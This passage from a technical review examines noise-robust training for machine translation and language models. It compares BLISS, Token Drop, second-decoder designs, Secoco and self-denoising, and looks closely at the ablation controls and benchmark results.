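BLISS has the best score in all five columns, though it ties with two other methods on English-Romanian. On English-German it beats SwitchOut by 0.4 points and Blank, the best baseline there, by 0.3. On German-English it beats the best baseline by 0.1. Only its English-German and grammar correction scores are significantly better than the best baseline.

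Readers would have trouble noticing BLISS's gains over the plain Transformer. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that, averaged over all kinds of system pairs, a BLEU difference of 0.52 predicts the human preference 55% of the time and a difference of 0.78 predicts it 60% of the time, though the predictions are more reliable for systems as closely related as these two.

BLISS's advantage is clearest in grammar correction, where it mostly comes from finding more errors. Its recall was 36.3%, compared with 33.8% for the plain Transformer and no more than 34.2% for any baseline. Its precision was 60.2%, about the same as SwitchOut's 60.3%.

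This result is slightly odd, because in grammar correction the "clean" input is itself full of errors. If a learner writes "He go to school" and the program replaces "go" with "piano", token recovery rewards the encoder for restoring "go", while the decoder has to output "goes". Token recovery may still help by training the encoder to detect words that don't fit their context. The input and output also share a language and most of their words, so an encoder vector that identifies the original word is more directly useful to the decoder than it would be in translation.

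The comparison favours BLISS in that Zhang and colleagues chose γ and the two caps separately for each task but ran the simpler baselines at one fixed setting. They report that BLISS beat the plain Transformer in grammar correction at every setting they tried, so that result doesn't depend on careful tuning. But tuning might have helped the baselines more. Shuffle lowered F0.5 by 3.9 points, mainly by reducing precision from 58.7% to 52.5%. The model may have learned to reorder sentences that were already in order. BLISS also shuffles, but far less often, which may explain part of its lead.

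### What the ablation leaves out

To measure what each part of BLISS contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed the parts one or two at a time.

| Version | German-English | English-Romanian | English-German | Grammar correction | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 35.1 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 51.2 | 36.8 |
| Full BLISS | 35.7 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 37.3 |
| Without token recovery | 35.6 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 51.3 | 37.0 |
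| Without position prediction | 35.6 | 35.3 | 26.9 | 52.7 | 37.1 |
| Without the rule for varying l | 35.6 | 35.2 | 26.9 | 52.6 | 37.0 |
| Without corruption | 35.5 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 52.3 | 36.8 |

The table lacks a control with the corruption and neither loss. One could try to estimate its score by taking the full score and subtracting the drops in score from removing each loss separately. On German-English, this gives 35.5 for corruption alone, so the two losses would account for 0.2 of the 0.6-point gain. On English-German, it gives 26.4, which is below the plain Transformer, so the losses would account for more than the entire gain.

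Both estimates are unreliable because they depend on the effects of the two losses adding up. The English-German column suggests that they don't. Removing any single part there lowers the score by 0.4 or 0.5 points, which is almost all of the model's gain over the plain Transformer. The parts may work only in combination. The full model may also have had a lucky run, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

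Removing token recovery hurts performance most in grammar correction, where F0.5 falls from 53.2 to 51.3. Recall drops from 36.3% to 32.0%, below the plain Transformer's 33.8%. This is the paper's best evidence that a recovery loss helps. Corruption without token recovery may still help in this task, because the Dropout baseline also has no recovery loss and scores 52.6.

Surprisingly, the version of BLISS without corruption beats the plain Transformer by 0.4 BLEU points on both smaller translation sets and by 1.1 points of F0.5 in grammar correction. By the paper's description, this version keeps both recovery losses but trains on clean sentences, so the classifiers only have to predict the tokens and positions that the encoder received, which is already easy with ordinary encoders. The gains are half or more of BLISS's gain on each of these tasks, and none of them can come from denoising.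 The losses may act as a general regulariser by keeping each encoder vector tied to its own token. Differences between runs could also produce gains of a few tenths of a BLEU point, though probably not the 1.1 points in grammar correction.

The closest control is still the SwitchOut comparison, where the two losses added 0.2 BLEU in translation, 0.6 F0.5 in grammar correction and 0.2 ROUGE-L in summarisation. These gains are about a third of BLISS's total gain over the plain Transformer in the first two tasks, and two fifths in summarisation. The control is imperfect because the paper doesn't report whether the combined system applied SwitchOut to as many sentences as SwitchOut alone did.

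### Tests on noisy sentences

All the scores so far are for clean test sets. In the English-German noise tests, Zhang and colleagues report that BLISS's scores fell less than those of the plain Transformer and the other methods as the share of shuffled or replaced words rose from 2% to 16%.

The model is tested on the same two kinds of noise it was trained on, which Belinkov and Bisk identified as the easy case. The lowest levels of shuffling are also very mild. In a sentence of 25 words, 4% is a single word, and shuffling a span of one word changes nothing. At 16%, the span is four words.

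Zhang and colleagues also compared the full model with versions that lacked one of the two recovery losses, on German-English and English-Romanian. Removing a loss made the scores fall faster under noise, but the effect was relatively small on German-English, and also when the noise consisted of replaced words. They suggest that the German-English set has too few sentences, and that replaced words are easy enough for the model to handle without the extra losses.

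If they are right about replacement, the losses mostly protect against disordered words. This would make some sense, because a shuffled sentence still contains all its words and the encoder can in principle restore it completely. After a replacement, the encoder can only guess the original word from context. But token recovery trains the encoder to make such guesses, so the small effect on replaced words counts against the simple explanation that BLISS is robust because its encoder has learned to restore missing words.

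None of these tests includes a model trained on corrupted sentences with neither loss, so they can't show how much of the robustness comes from the corruption itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that BLISS's encoder did slightly better than a plain one on a set of linguistic tests, but that comparison lacked the same control.

### Token Drop

Another group had already tested its own method in a cleaner experiment. In *Token Drop mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained one model with the corruption alone, then added each recovery loss separately and both together.

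Their program drops each source token independently with 15% probability. A 20-token sentence loses three tokens on average and stays intact only 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). The 15% rate is about seven times the replacement rate in BLISS. The program also drops tokens from the decoder's input, at rates of 30% for Chinese-English and 20% for English-Romanian.

There are three ways to drop a token. Zero-Out sets its embedding to zero, Drop-Tag replaces the token with a special placeholder, and Unk-Tag replaces it with the vocabulary's existing symbol for unknown words. Unk-Tag needs no new symbol and performs about as well as Drop-Tag, so the recovery losses use it.

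The token-recovery classifier reuses the source embedding matrix instead of learning its own. This saves parameters and lets the loss also train the embeddings directly. Unlike BLISS, the method computes this loss only for the dropped tokens, so the loss doesn't reward copying.

The other loss is a detection loss. A linear classifier looks at each encoder vector and predicts whether the program dropped the token there, without having to name it. The complete objective is

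L = L_translation + α · L_detection + β · L_recovery

with α and β both set to 1. BLISS uses 0.005 for its weights, so in Token Drop the recovery losses count for 200 times as much relative to the translation loss.

The table gives BLEU scores. The Chinese-English figure is the average over five test sets.

| Training | Chinese-English | English-Romanian | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 45.47 | 34.60 | 33.96 |
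| Zero-Out | 46.08 | 35.21 | 35.00 |
| Drop-Tag | 47.24 | 35.34 | 35.19 |
| Unk-Tag | 47.16 | 35.28 | 35.13 |
| Unk-Tag + detection | 47.39 | 35.49 | 35.38 |
| Unk-Tag + token recovery | 47.75 | 35.75 | 35.38 |
| Unk-Tag + both | 47.84 | 35.67 | 35.69 |

On Chinese-English, corruption alone raises the score by 1.69 points, which is 71% of the total gain, and the two losses together add another 0.68. The split is similar for Romanian. Corruption alone adds 0.68 points when translating from English and 1.17 when translating into English, and the losses add another 0.39 and 0.56. Crediting the losses with the full method's entire gain over the plain Transformer would therefore overstate their effect roughly threefold.

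Token recovery is the more dependable of the two losses. On its own, it adds 0.59, 0.47 and 0.25 points and improves the score on all five Chinese-English test sets. Detection alone adds between 0.21 and 0.25 points on average but lowers the score on two of those sets. Adding detection to token recovery changes the results by +0.09, −0.08 and +0.31 points.

On Chinese-English, switching from a zero vector to the unknown-word symbol adds 1.08 points, more than both losses together. Zhang, Duan and colleagues explain that a zero vector cannot learn anything from its context in the encoder's layers, whereas the symbol has a trainable embedding. The gap is much smaller for Romanian, at 0.07 and 0.13 points. Comparing Unk-Tag plus the losses against a Zero-Out control would have shown a large effect on Chinese-English, most of it unrelated to recovery.

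BLISS and Token Drop share one translation task, the English-Romanian set with 610,000 pairs. The papers compute BLEU differently, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. BLISS gains 0.8 points in total. Token Drop gains 0.68 points from corruption alone and 1.07 with both losses added. Its corruption is heavier than that in BLISS and also affects the decoder. On this set, well-chosen corruption alone therefore nearly matches the gain from the full BLISS method.

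The two experiments closest to a proper control both show small gains in translation, 0.2 points for BLISS and 0.4 to 0.7 for Token Drop. In speech recognition, however, adding a loss for predicting the clean text from the encoder made results slightly worse in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Koch, Zeyer and colleagues, 2025), which trained an encoder-decoder model with 466 million parameters to correct a speech recogniser's output. The decoder of this model already learns to write the clean text, so the extra loss largely repeated the main task. A translation decoder writes in another language, so a loss for predicting the source text overlaps less with its main task.

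Koch and colleagues also show how much results can vary by chance. They trained one configuration three times with different random seeds and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the correct text. With the simplest way of generating output, the three runs scored 4.60%, 4.53% and 4.48% on the harder test set. With their best method, they scored 3.69%, 3.69% and 3.71%. Error rates don't convert into BLEU, but this variation shows why repeated runs would help in judging gains of a few tenths of a BLEU point. Neither Token Drop nor BLISS includes repeated runs.

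### Token Drop on incomplete inputs

Zhang, Duan and colleagues also tested their model on damaged sentences, replacing a share of the words in a Chinese-English validation set with the unknown-word symbol. They made 100 damaged versions of each sentence and averaged the BLEU scores.

| Words replaced | Plain Transformer | Token Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.44 | 48.75 |
| 5% | 39.26 | 46.55 |
| 10% | 30.83 | 44.12 |
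| 15% | 23.20 | 41.64 |

At 15%, the plain Transformer loses 24.2 points and Token Drop loses 7.1, but the table has no row for a model trained with Unk-Tag and no recovery loss. Such a model would also have seen 15% of its source tokens replaced with this symbol during training, so it would probably keep most of its score too. The results therefore don't show whether the recovery losses contribute to robustness.

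The test also creates a problem for the plain Transformer that ordinary errors do not, because the model's embedding for the unknown-word symbol is close to random. The symbol seldom appears in training, since the model can build nearly any word, even a misspelt one, from fragments.

The paper also compares Token Drop with the doubly adversarial method of Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, but it takes that method's scores from their published test with related words. The two methods were apparently tested on different kinds of noise, so Token Drop's lead of 1.75 points at the highest noise level doesn't show that it is more robust.

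### Does detecting damage teach the encoder to ignore it?

Zhang, Duan and colleagues say that the detection loss makes the model robust by making the encoder produce similar vectors for intact and dropped tokens. They call the encoder a generator and the classifier a discriminator, terms from adversarial training, in which one network is trained to produce outputs that another misclassifies.

Their objective does the opposite. It adds the detection loss to the total, and training adjusts both the classifier and the encoder to make the total smaller. The encoder can help by making dropped tokens easier to recognise. Suppose instead that its vectors were exactly the same whether or not the program had dropped a token. The classifier could then do no better than to predict a 15% chance of a drop everywhere, and the average loss would be

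−0.15 · ln 0.15 − 0.85 · ln 0.85 ≈ 0.42

per token. If the vectors differ enough for the classifier to be certain each time, the loss approaches zero. The encoder is therefore rewarded for moving away from similar vectors. To get the effect that the paper describes, the encoder would have to be trained to raise the detection loss while the classifier was trained to lower it.

The printed formula adds to the confusion. Its term for dropped tokens is 1 − log D, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that a token is intact. This term and the term for intact tokens are both smallest when D is 1, so a classifier could minimise the loss by calling every token intact. The dropped-token term is probably a misprint for the usual −log(1 − D), which is smallest when the classifier correctly identifies dropped tokens.

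A loss that preserves information about the damage in the encoder's vectors could still be useful. An encoder vector has 512 numbers, enough to hold both a good guess at the missing word and a sign that it is a guess. Token recovery rewards the good guess and detection rewards the sign, so the two losses need not conflict. The decoder could then rely less on guessed words and more on the rest of the sentence. Zhang, Duan and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the vectors of clean and damaged sentences, so their results don't show which of these happened.

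The gains from detection may be small simply because the task is too easy. Unk-Tag marks every dropped token with the same symbol, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues chose a linear classifier because the dropped tokens are so easy to spot. The residual connections probably carry the symbol's embedding to the top of the encoder, so the task requires hardly any understanding of the sentence. Once the classifier has learned to recognise the symbol, the loss is close to zero and provides little further training signal.

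Detection is harder when the damage is unmarked. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *E2S2*, tried detecting such damage with BART, an encoder-decoder model that others had pretrained to restore damaged text. They continued its pretraining on sentences with masked spans, shuffled tokens and random replacements. A classifier on the encoder's output labelled each token as shuffled, replaced or neither. The encoder has to judge whether a word fits its context to recognise a random replacement. The stated aim was for the encoder to distinguish the damaged tokens early and so help the decoder restore the text, which is what the loss rewards.

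Two models in the ablation differ only in whether their training included the detection loss. Both learned to rebuild the same kind of damaged sentences, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on standard language tests. Adding the detection loss raised the score from 60.4 to 63.6 on CoLA, which requires judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and from 90.3 to 91.9 on MRPC, which requires recognising paraphrases. On STS-B, a test of how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings rose from 87.4 to 88.8.

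These gains look larger than Token Drop's, although the scales differ. The CoLA figure may be unstable, since the validation set has only 1,043 sentences and adding a further loss lowered the score again to 61.6. All the tests used uncorrupted sentences, so they measure generalisation rather than robustness to noise.

Zhong and colleagues also report that their model scored 58.16 F0.5 on grammar correction, compared with 56.41 for the original BART. The two models differ in corruption and pretraining length as well as loss. Longer pretraining alone didn't help, since a version of BART pretrained for the same number of additional steps without the new corruption or loss did worse than the original. The gain could still come from the shuffled and replaced tokens, because the grammar test lacks the control used in the ablation for the other three tasks.

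## Writing out the corrected input: edit operations and second decoders

Token recovery makes one prediction at each position of the damaged sentence, so it can't properly handle errors that change the sentence's length. If someone leaves "bridge" out of "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain", the encoder has no position at which to predict it. If someone types "the the", one position has no matching word in the clean sentence. Three designs from 2019 to 2021 recover the whole clean sentence instead. Two use a second decoder to write it out, and the third predicts the deletions and insertions that would repair the input. The papers describing these designs reach quite different conclusions about whether this helps.

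### A denoising decoder that feeds the translator

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*, built a French-English system for the WMT 2019 robustness task, a competition in translating Reddit posts. The encoder reads the noisy French sentence x̃. A denoising decoder then writes a clean French sentence x, and a translation decoder writes the English translation y. Each layer of the translation decoder draws on both the encoder's vectors and the denoising decoder's. It computes a weighted mix of each, A_n for the noisy sentence and A_c for the clean one, and combines them with a learned matrix W and a learned vector b:

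A = W[A_n; A_c] + b

In principle, the translation decoder can take corrected words from one source and details such as emoji from the other. The loss has one term for each decoder:

L = −λ · log P(x|x̃) − (1 − λ) · log P(y|x̃, x)

With λ set to 0.5, the two terms count equally. The second term includes x because the denoising decoder works from the true clean sentence during training. At test time it has only its own output, so the translation decoder trains with perfect corrections but then receives imperfect ones. The system generates several corrections, then several translations for each, and keeps the one with the best combined score. With five corrections and five translations of each, it would compare 25 translations.

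Training requires triples of a noisy sentence, its clean version and a translation, and hardly any exist. The researchers therefore used translation models to generate the missing parts. For European Parliament proceedings and news commentary, they had clean French and English, so they generated noisy French by translating the English with a model trained partly on Reddit posts, using a tag that selected that style. For the Reddit posts in MTNT, they had noisy French with English translations, and they generated the "clean" French by translating the English.

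The table shows BLEU on two test sets of French Reddit posts.

| Model and training | Original MTNT test | Competition test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, clean text | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| Plain Transformer, then synthetic noise | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Two decoders, synthetic noise | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Plain Transformer, synthetic noise, then real posts | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Two decoders, synthetic noise, then real posts | 31.7 | 32.8 |

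The second row shows the results of corruption alone. Compared with that, the denoising decoder adds nothing on the first test set and 3.2 points on the second, and it's unclear why two sets of the same kind differ so much. After further training on real posts, the plain model is ahead by 2.4 and 3.2 points on the two sets. The paper's headline result is a gain of 7.1 points over the plain Transformer trained on clean text, but the plain Transformer gains 10.3 points from the same two kinds of noisy data. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to the noisy data rather than the denoising task.

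They also read some of the output and found that the translation decoder mostly ignored the denoised sentence. This often helped, because the denoising decoder introduced errors. It changed the username "xQc" to "XVC", and the translation had "XQC". It changed "PC" to "peloton", and the translation had "pellets", while the plain model trained on synthetic noise correctly kept "pc". In a third sentence, it changed a misspelt French phrase for "double negative" to "double voie" (double track), and this time the translation decoder followed it and wrote "double-track".

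Zhou and colleagues suspect that the synthetic triples were poor. In most of them, the noisy French is a machine translation of the English, so its wording differs from the clean French throughout, not just where there are errors. A decoder trained on such pairs learns to paraphrase. It rewrote the casual "Tu veux dire comme xQc?" as a formal question beginning "Avez-vous l'intention de parler de". The machine-translated French is probably also closer to the English than the original French is, so training would tend to make the translation decoder rely on the noisy version. They suggest restricting the denoising decoder to small edits that keep the meaning.

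### A correction decoder for training only

In *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, Li, Rei and Specia also add a second decoder, but the translation decoder never sees its output. Both decoders read the encoder's vectors for the noisy sentence. One writes the clean English sentence and the other writes the French or German translation. The loss is

L = −log P(y|x̃) − λ · log P(x|x̃)

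The second term can improve translation only by improving the encoder. Translation doesn't use the correction decoder, so that decoder adds no translation time and its errors can't affect the translation.

The researchers trained on Multi30K, a set of about 30,000 image captions with translations. Their program changed up to n words in each caption, using one of three kinds of error: a similarly spelt word ("staring" for "starting"), a homophone ("flour" for "flower") or a keyboard slip ("bicycld" for "bicycle"). The test captions had the same kinds of errors and the same limit n. The table gives METEOR scores on one of the two test sets, averaged over three training runs.

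| Most words changed per caption | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-French, corruption alone | 64.2 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 51.8 | 49.4 |
| English-French, with correction loss | 64.9 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| English-German, corruption alone | 47.2 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| English-German, with correction loss | 47.9 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 |

The correction loss helps at every noise level, by 0.7 points at the lowest and by 5.6 and 4.4 at the highest. On the second test set it adds 0.7 to 4.0 points. The repeated runs make these results more reliable than those of BLISS and Token Drop.

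However, the control is weak at the highest noise level. The program changes only words of more than two letters, and "a pink flower is starting to bloom" has just four of these, so with a limit of ten it can damage every content word. The English-French control was trained only on such captions, and on clean captions it scored 19.8 points below the 70.6 of the model trained on clean text. A control trained on an equal mix of clean and noisy captions lost only 2.3 points. Li, Rei and Specia don't report how the mixed control does on noisy captions, so the gain of 5.6 may partly make up for a poor choice of training data. This objection is weaker for the gains at lower noise levels, because the control loses only 1.5 points on clean text at n = 1 and 2.4 at n = 2.

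One example suggests how the correction loss works. The control translated "bicycld" as "casque" (helmet), while the model with the loss wrote "vélo" (bicycle). These models treat each whole word as one token, so "bicycld" is no more similar to "bicycle" than "helmet" is. The control has to learn separately that "bicycld", "bocycle" and every other variant should become "vélo", and each variant appears rarely in 30,000 captions. The correction loss links all of them to "bicycle". This explains at most part of the gain, because the loss helps about as much when the vocabulary consists of word fragments. In models that also receive the photograph, it adds 4.3 points at the highest noise level with fragments and 4.4 with whole words.

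Some errors leave too little information to recover the original word. When the program changed "orange ball" to "strange ball", both text-only models translated "strange", and the correction decoder guessed "old ball".

The correction decoder was also rather unreliable when there were few errors. Only 41.9% of the text-only model's edits were right at n = 1, against 72.5% at n = 10, so a translator that relied on the written corrections would have taken in many new mistakes. The encoder still improved with the correction loss. For models trained and tested at n = 4, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for clean and noisy words rose from 0.935 to 0.946, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

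The best value of λ rose with the noise, from 0.2 for one or two changed words to 0.4 for four or six and 0.8 for ten. Raising λ always improved the corrections, but beyond some point it made the translations worse.

#### Unseen noise and clean text

Li, Rei and Specia trained models at n = 4 and then varied the amount of noise in the test captions. They tested models with and without photographs, but they report the effect of the correction loss only for models given photographs. For those models, it added 1.2 points with one changed word and 2.8 with up to ten, so it still helped when the amount of noise differed from training.

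They also replaced words with the unknown-word symbol, which the training noise did not include. On these inputs, the correction loss raised scores by 0.9 to 1.4 points. With four words replaced, the model scored 36.1 when trained with the correction loss and 34.8 without it. Both scores are far below the roughly 71 on clean captions, so correction training recovered only a small part of the drop. The gain was smaller than on familiar errors, but it is some evidence that the encoder learned to use context in addition to a list of misspellings.

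The same tests show that the loss makes heavy training noise more useful. Raising the limit on training noise from four words to ten barely changed the score on the noisiest captions without the loss (51.0 to 51.1), but improved it from 53.8 to 55.5 with the loss, although the researchers also raised λ.

The correction loss did not hurt performance on clean text. With an equal mix of clean and noisy training captions, the image models with the correction loss dropped 0.9 points on clean captions at n = 4, compared with 1.7 points for those without it. At n = 10, the drops were 2.1 and 2.4 points, respectively.

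### Deletions and insertions

Most damaged sentences are largely correct, so rewriting them in full is wasteful and risks changing correct words. *Secoco* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trains the encoder to predict edits instead. Its example pairs the clean sequence "abcd" with the damaged version "abbd".

1. A deletion predictor looks at the encoder's vector for each token and gives 1 for "delete" or 0 for "keep". The right answer for "abbd" is 0010, which removes the second "b" and leaves "abd".
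2. The encoder reads "abd". An insertion predictor looks at each gap between neighbouring tokens and chooses a token to insert or a special "nothing" token. The right answer is 00c: nothing before "a", nothing between "a" and "b", and "c" between "b" and "d".
3. The result is "abcd".

The deletion predictor is a small classifier like the one in Token Drop's detection loss. The insertion predictor joins the vectors on either side of a gap and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, plus one for inserting nothing:

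P(w|gap j) = softmax([h_j; h_(j+1)] · Z)

Here Z is a learned matrix. Deletion and insertion together can turn any sentence into any other. Replacing a wrong word takes one of each, and moving a misplaced word takes a deletion in one place and an insertion in another.

A program makes the training examples by randomly inserting and deleting tokens in clean sentences, so the edits that would undo the damage are known. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the translation loss and the two predictors' losses. Each training example contains only one round of editing, even if a full repair would take several.

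The trained model can run in two ways at test time. Secoco-E2E skips both predictors and translates the noisy sentence directly, so the edits affect the translation only through what the encoder learned from them during training. Secoco-Edit predicts and applies edits until the sentence stops changing, then translates the result. Given "We has things to to do today", it replaces "has" with "have" and removes the extra "to" in the first round, then adds a full stop in the second. It takes 2.3 rounds on average.

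Wang and colleagues tested both versions on three noisy test sets. The first is Chinese television dialogue with missing pronouns, missing punctuation and typos. The second is Chinese speech with errors from a speech recogniser, and the third is English news with random insertions, deletions and repetitions. The table shows BLEU and the average time per sentence.

| Method | Dialogue | Speech | English-German | Milliseconds |
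|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 31.8 | 11.1 | 24.5 | 22 |
| Corruption alone | 32.6 | 11.7 | 24.8 | 21 |
| Repair, then translate | 33.2 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 36 |
| Reconstruction | 33.7 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 21 |
| Secoco-Edit | 34.1 | 12.3 | 25.2 | 24 |
| Secoco-E2E | 34.8 | 12.4 | 25.1 | 22 |

Secoco-E2E beats corruption alone by 2.2, 0.7 and 0.3 points. On the dialogue set, the edit losses contribute almost three quarters of the total gain, whereas in Token Drop corruption contributed about 70%. The other two gains are small, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. It also gives no scores for clean text, so some of the improvement could come from better translation in general.

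"Reconstruction" is the team's own version of the design by Zhou and colleagues. Its scores differ from those of corruption alone by +1.1, +0.1 and −0.2 points, about as uneven as the gains in the original study. It also translates as fast as the plain Transformer. Generating a corrected input first would probably slow it down, so this version may use its denoising decoder only in training.

Most of the same researchers had already tried a simpler loss on this dialogue set. *Autocorrect in the Process of Translation* (2021) uses a detection loss that also covers the kind of error. The encoder labels each token as correct, a typo, or next to a missing pronoun or punctuation mark, but does not supply the correction. The plain model scored 32.7 BLEU. Corruption alone raised this to 34.1, and adding labelling raised it to 35.9. The plain model scored 36.8 when people had corrected every error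 in the input, so labelling closed most of the gap that corruption alone had left.

The labelling loss added 1.8 points and Secoco's edit losses added 2.2 on the same sentences. The studies used different model sizes and amounts of context, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an encoder can get much of the benefit from finding the errors without learning to write the missing words.

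### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about whether the translation model should take the corrected sentence as input. Secoco offers the fairest comparison because its two versions share one trained model. That model averages 23.9 BLEU when given the corrected sentence and 24.1 when given the noisy one, so the written correction does not help it, although learning to predict the correction improved the encoder. The design by Li, Rei and Specia relies on the encoder alone and also shows gains. Zhou and colleagues designed their system to pass the correction to the translation decoder, which had to ignore the denoising decoder's mistakes.

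But Zhou and colleagues' loss also trains the encoder, so it should have brought some of the same benefit. The quality of their noise may explain why it brought so little. In the other two studies, a program corrupts particular words and leaves the rest unchanged, so the clean sentence is a precise target and the encoder can reduce the loss by learning which words are wrong. With their back-translated noise, much of the target is a different wording of the same meaning, and the encoder can't predict an arbitrary choice of words, however well it handles errors.

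Their weighting may have made this worse. Setting λ to 0.5 in their formula gives the denoising term as much weight as translation. Li, Rei and Specia got their best translations at low noise with a fifth of that weight, and Reddit posts contain few misspellings. During the final training on real posts, half of the loss trained the model to imitate machine-made French, while the plain model was trained only on translation. This could explain the plain model's lead at that stage, but the paper reports only one weight.

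The two studies with positive results benefited from training noise that resembled their test noise. Li, Rei and Specia used the same three kinds of error in training and testing, and Secoco used training errors that imitated those in each test set. Even when the categories match, artificial errors can differ a lot from real ones. The labelling model in *Autocorrect in the Process of Translation* found 64.2% of artificial typos but only 31.0% of the real ones in the dialogue set. On sentences with typos, it translated no better than a model trained with corruption alone, scoring 28.7 BLEU against 28.8. Its advantage came from other sentences, including those with missing punctuation, where it scored 34.3 against 33.0.

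Data size is a less convincing explanation. Secoco's largest gain came with 48 million sentence pairs and its smallest with 4.5 million, although an extra loss should help more with a small training set such as Multi30K, where the encoder learns less about rare misspellings from the translations alone. The kind of noise also differed between Secoco's tests, and the random deletions in the English-German set remove words that no encoder could recover with certainty.

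Of the three groups, only Zhou and colleagues added real noisy training data. It raised the plain model's BLEU scores by 9.5 and 8.9 points, several times more than any of the three designs gained over corruption alone. Part of this gain comes from adapting to the style of the posts, but a team that can collect a few thousand real examples with translations should probably still do that before adding a second decoder.

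### Correcting first, then translating

A much simpler approach is to train one model to correct the text and another to translate it. The two can be replaced separately, and the corrector works even with a translation system that only its owner can retrain. But the translator receives only the corrected sentence, so it can't recover anything the corrector got wrong.

In the Secoco experiments, this pipeline beat corruption alone by 0.6 points on dialogue and 0.2 on English-German, but lost by 0.3 on speech. It scored below Secoco-E2E on all three and took 64% longer per sentence. In *Autocorrect in the Process of Translation*, the pipeline and corruption alone scored nearly the same, at 34.0 and 34.1, but differed greatly on pronouns, which Chinese speakers often omit. Where the pronoun was missing, the pipeline produced the right English one in 29.8% of cases and corruption alone in 45.5%.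 A Chinese sentence is usually fine without the pronoun, so a corrector can easily leave it out. English grammar normally requires one, so a translation decoder trained on such sentences gets practice in choosing it.

Correction and noise training can also work together. Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) combined the two in *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers* and recovered 1.9 of the 3.1 BLEU points lost to grammatical errors.

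The case for a separate corrector has weakened as translation models have improved. Peters and Martins tested two correctors in front of four English-French systems. The correctors were JamSpell, a fast spellchecker that looks at three words at a time, and mT5-Large, a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model that they trained to correct spelling. When at least half the words contained artificial typos, mT5 raised the score of the small conventional system by more than 40 COMET points. It helped NLLB and the language model Tower less, and slightly lowered the score of GPT-3.5. On clean text, mT5 lowered scores by at most 0.11 points in four translation directions.

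On real Reddit posts, however, both correctors lowered the scores of all four systems by at least a point. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and made 34.5% worse, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and made 23.8% worse. Peters and Martins also calculated that always choosing the best of the three translations (with no corrector, JamSpell or mT5) would add about a point. But this requires knowing the reference translation, and the two systems they also fine-tuned on Reddit posts did better with fine-tuning than with this selection.

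These correctors were trained on other kinds of text, and most words in the posts were already right. A corrector that changes slang and names can easily do more damage than the typos it removes. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) likewise describes recent large models as handling non-standard writing better without a separate normalisation step.

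### Language models that correct their own input

A general-purpose language model can do the correcting itself. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and on Flan-T5 Large, an encoder-decoder model. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text is positive or negative, and whether a passage answers a question. The researchers damaged only the instruction, for example by changing "Evaluate" to "Evaluane" or "Estimating". For each instruction, a program searched for the changes that lowered accuracy most.

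In self-denoising, the model first receives the damaged instruction with a few examples of corrections and writes a repaired version. It then uses this version for the task. The researchers also repeated the correction up to five times, and they fine-tuned the models on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean text. They measured the share of accuracy that each method failed to protect:

drop = 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction / accuracy with the clean one)

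| Method | Drop, character edits | Drop, word replacements | Average reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7% | 17.4% | |
| Majority vote over five rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training for similar internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated self-denoising after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

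Self-denoising nearly eliminated the effect of misspellings. Without fine-tuning, it did much less against replaced words, which leave the instruction correctly spelt but slightly change its meaning. Fine-tuning helped with replaced words, though the training pairs included damage from the same word-replacement program as the test. It also made the models worse at handling misspellings and lowered accuracy on clean instructions from 80.1% to 79.1%. The other two versions of self-denoising left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Repeated self-denoising reduced the average drop from 19.2% to 11.9% for Llama 3 and from 5.9% to 2.1% for Flan-T5, which had less to gain.

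These results are better than those of the translation pipelines, but correction is also easier here. An instruction is a single line in standard English with no slang or usernames, and the model has to correct it only once for thousands of test examples. The search may also have found wordings that happened to confuse these particular models, in which case almost any rewriting would help. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test a model fine-tuned on the tasks with damaged instructions and no correction, so they can't compare self-denoising with training on damaged instructions alone.

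*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that writing out the clean text can help. The researchers inserted an invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems, which splits "the" into six tokens. Without its extended reasoning mode, the model Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 43.4% of the damaged ones. When they told it to remove the noise first, it solved 66.0%, and with one worked example it solved 78.8%.

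Without any instruction to clean up the text, the model solved 93% of the problems it happened to rewrite correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with errors and 33% of those it didn't rewrite. Easier problems are probably also easier to rewrite, so these figures overstate how much correct rewriting helps, but the low score after faulty rewriting reflects the same weakness that the translation pipelines have. A language model has one advantage over those pipelines, since the damaged text stays in its context and the model can still consult it after writing the correction.

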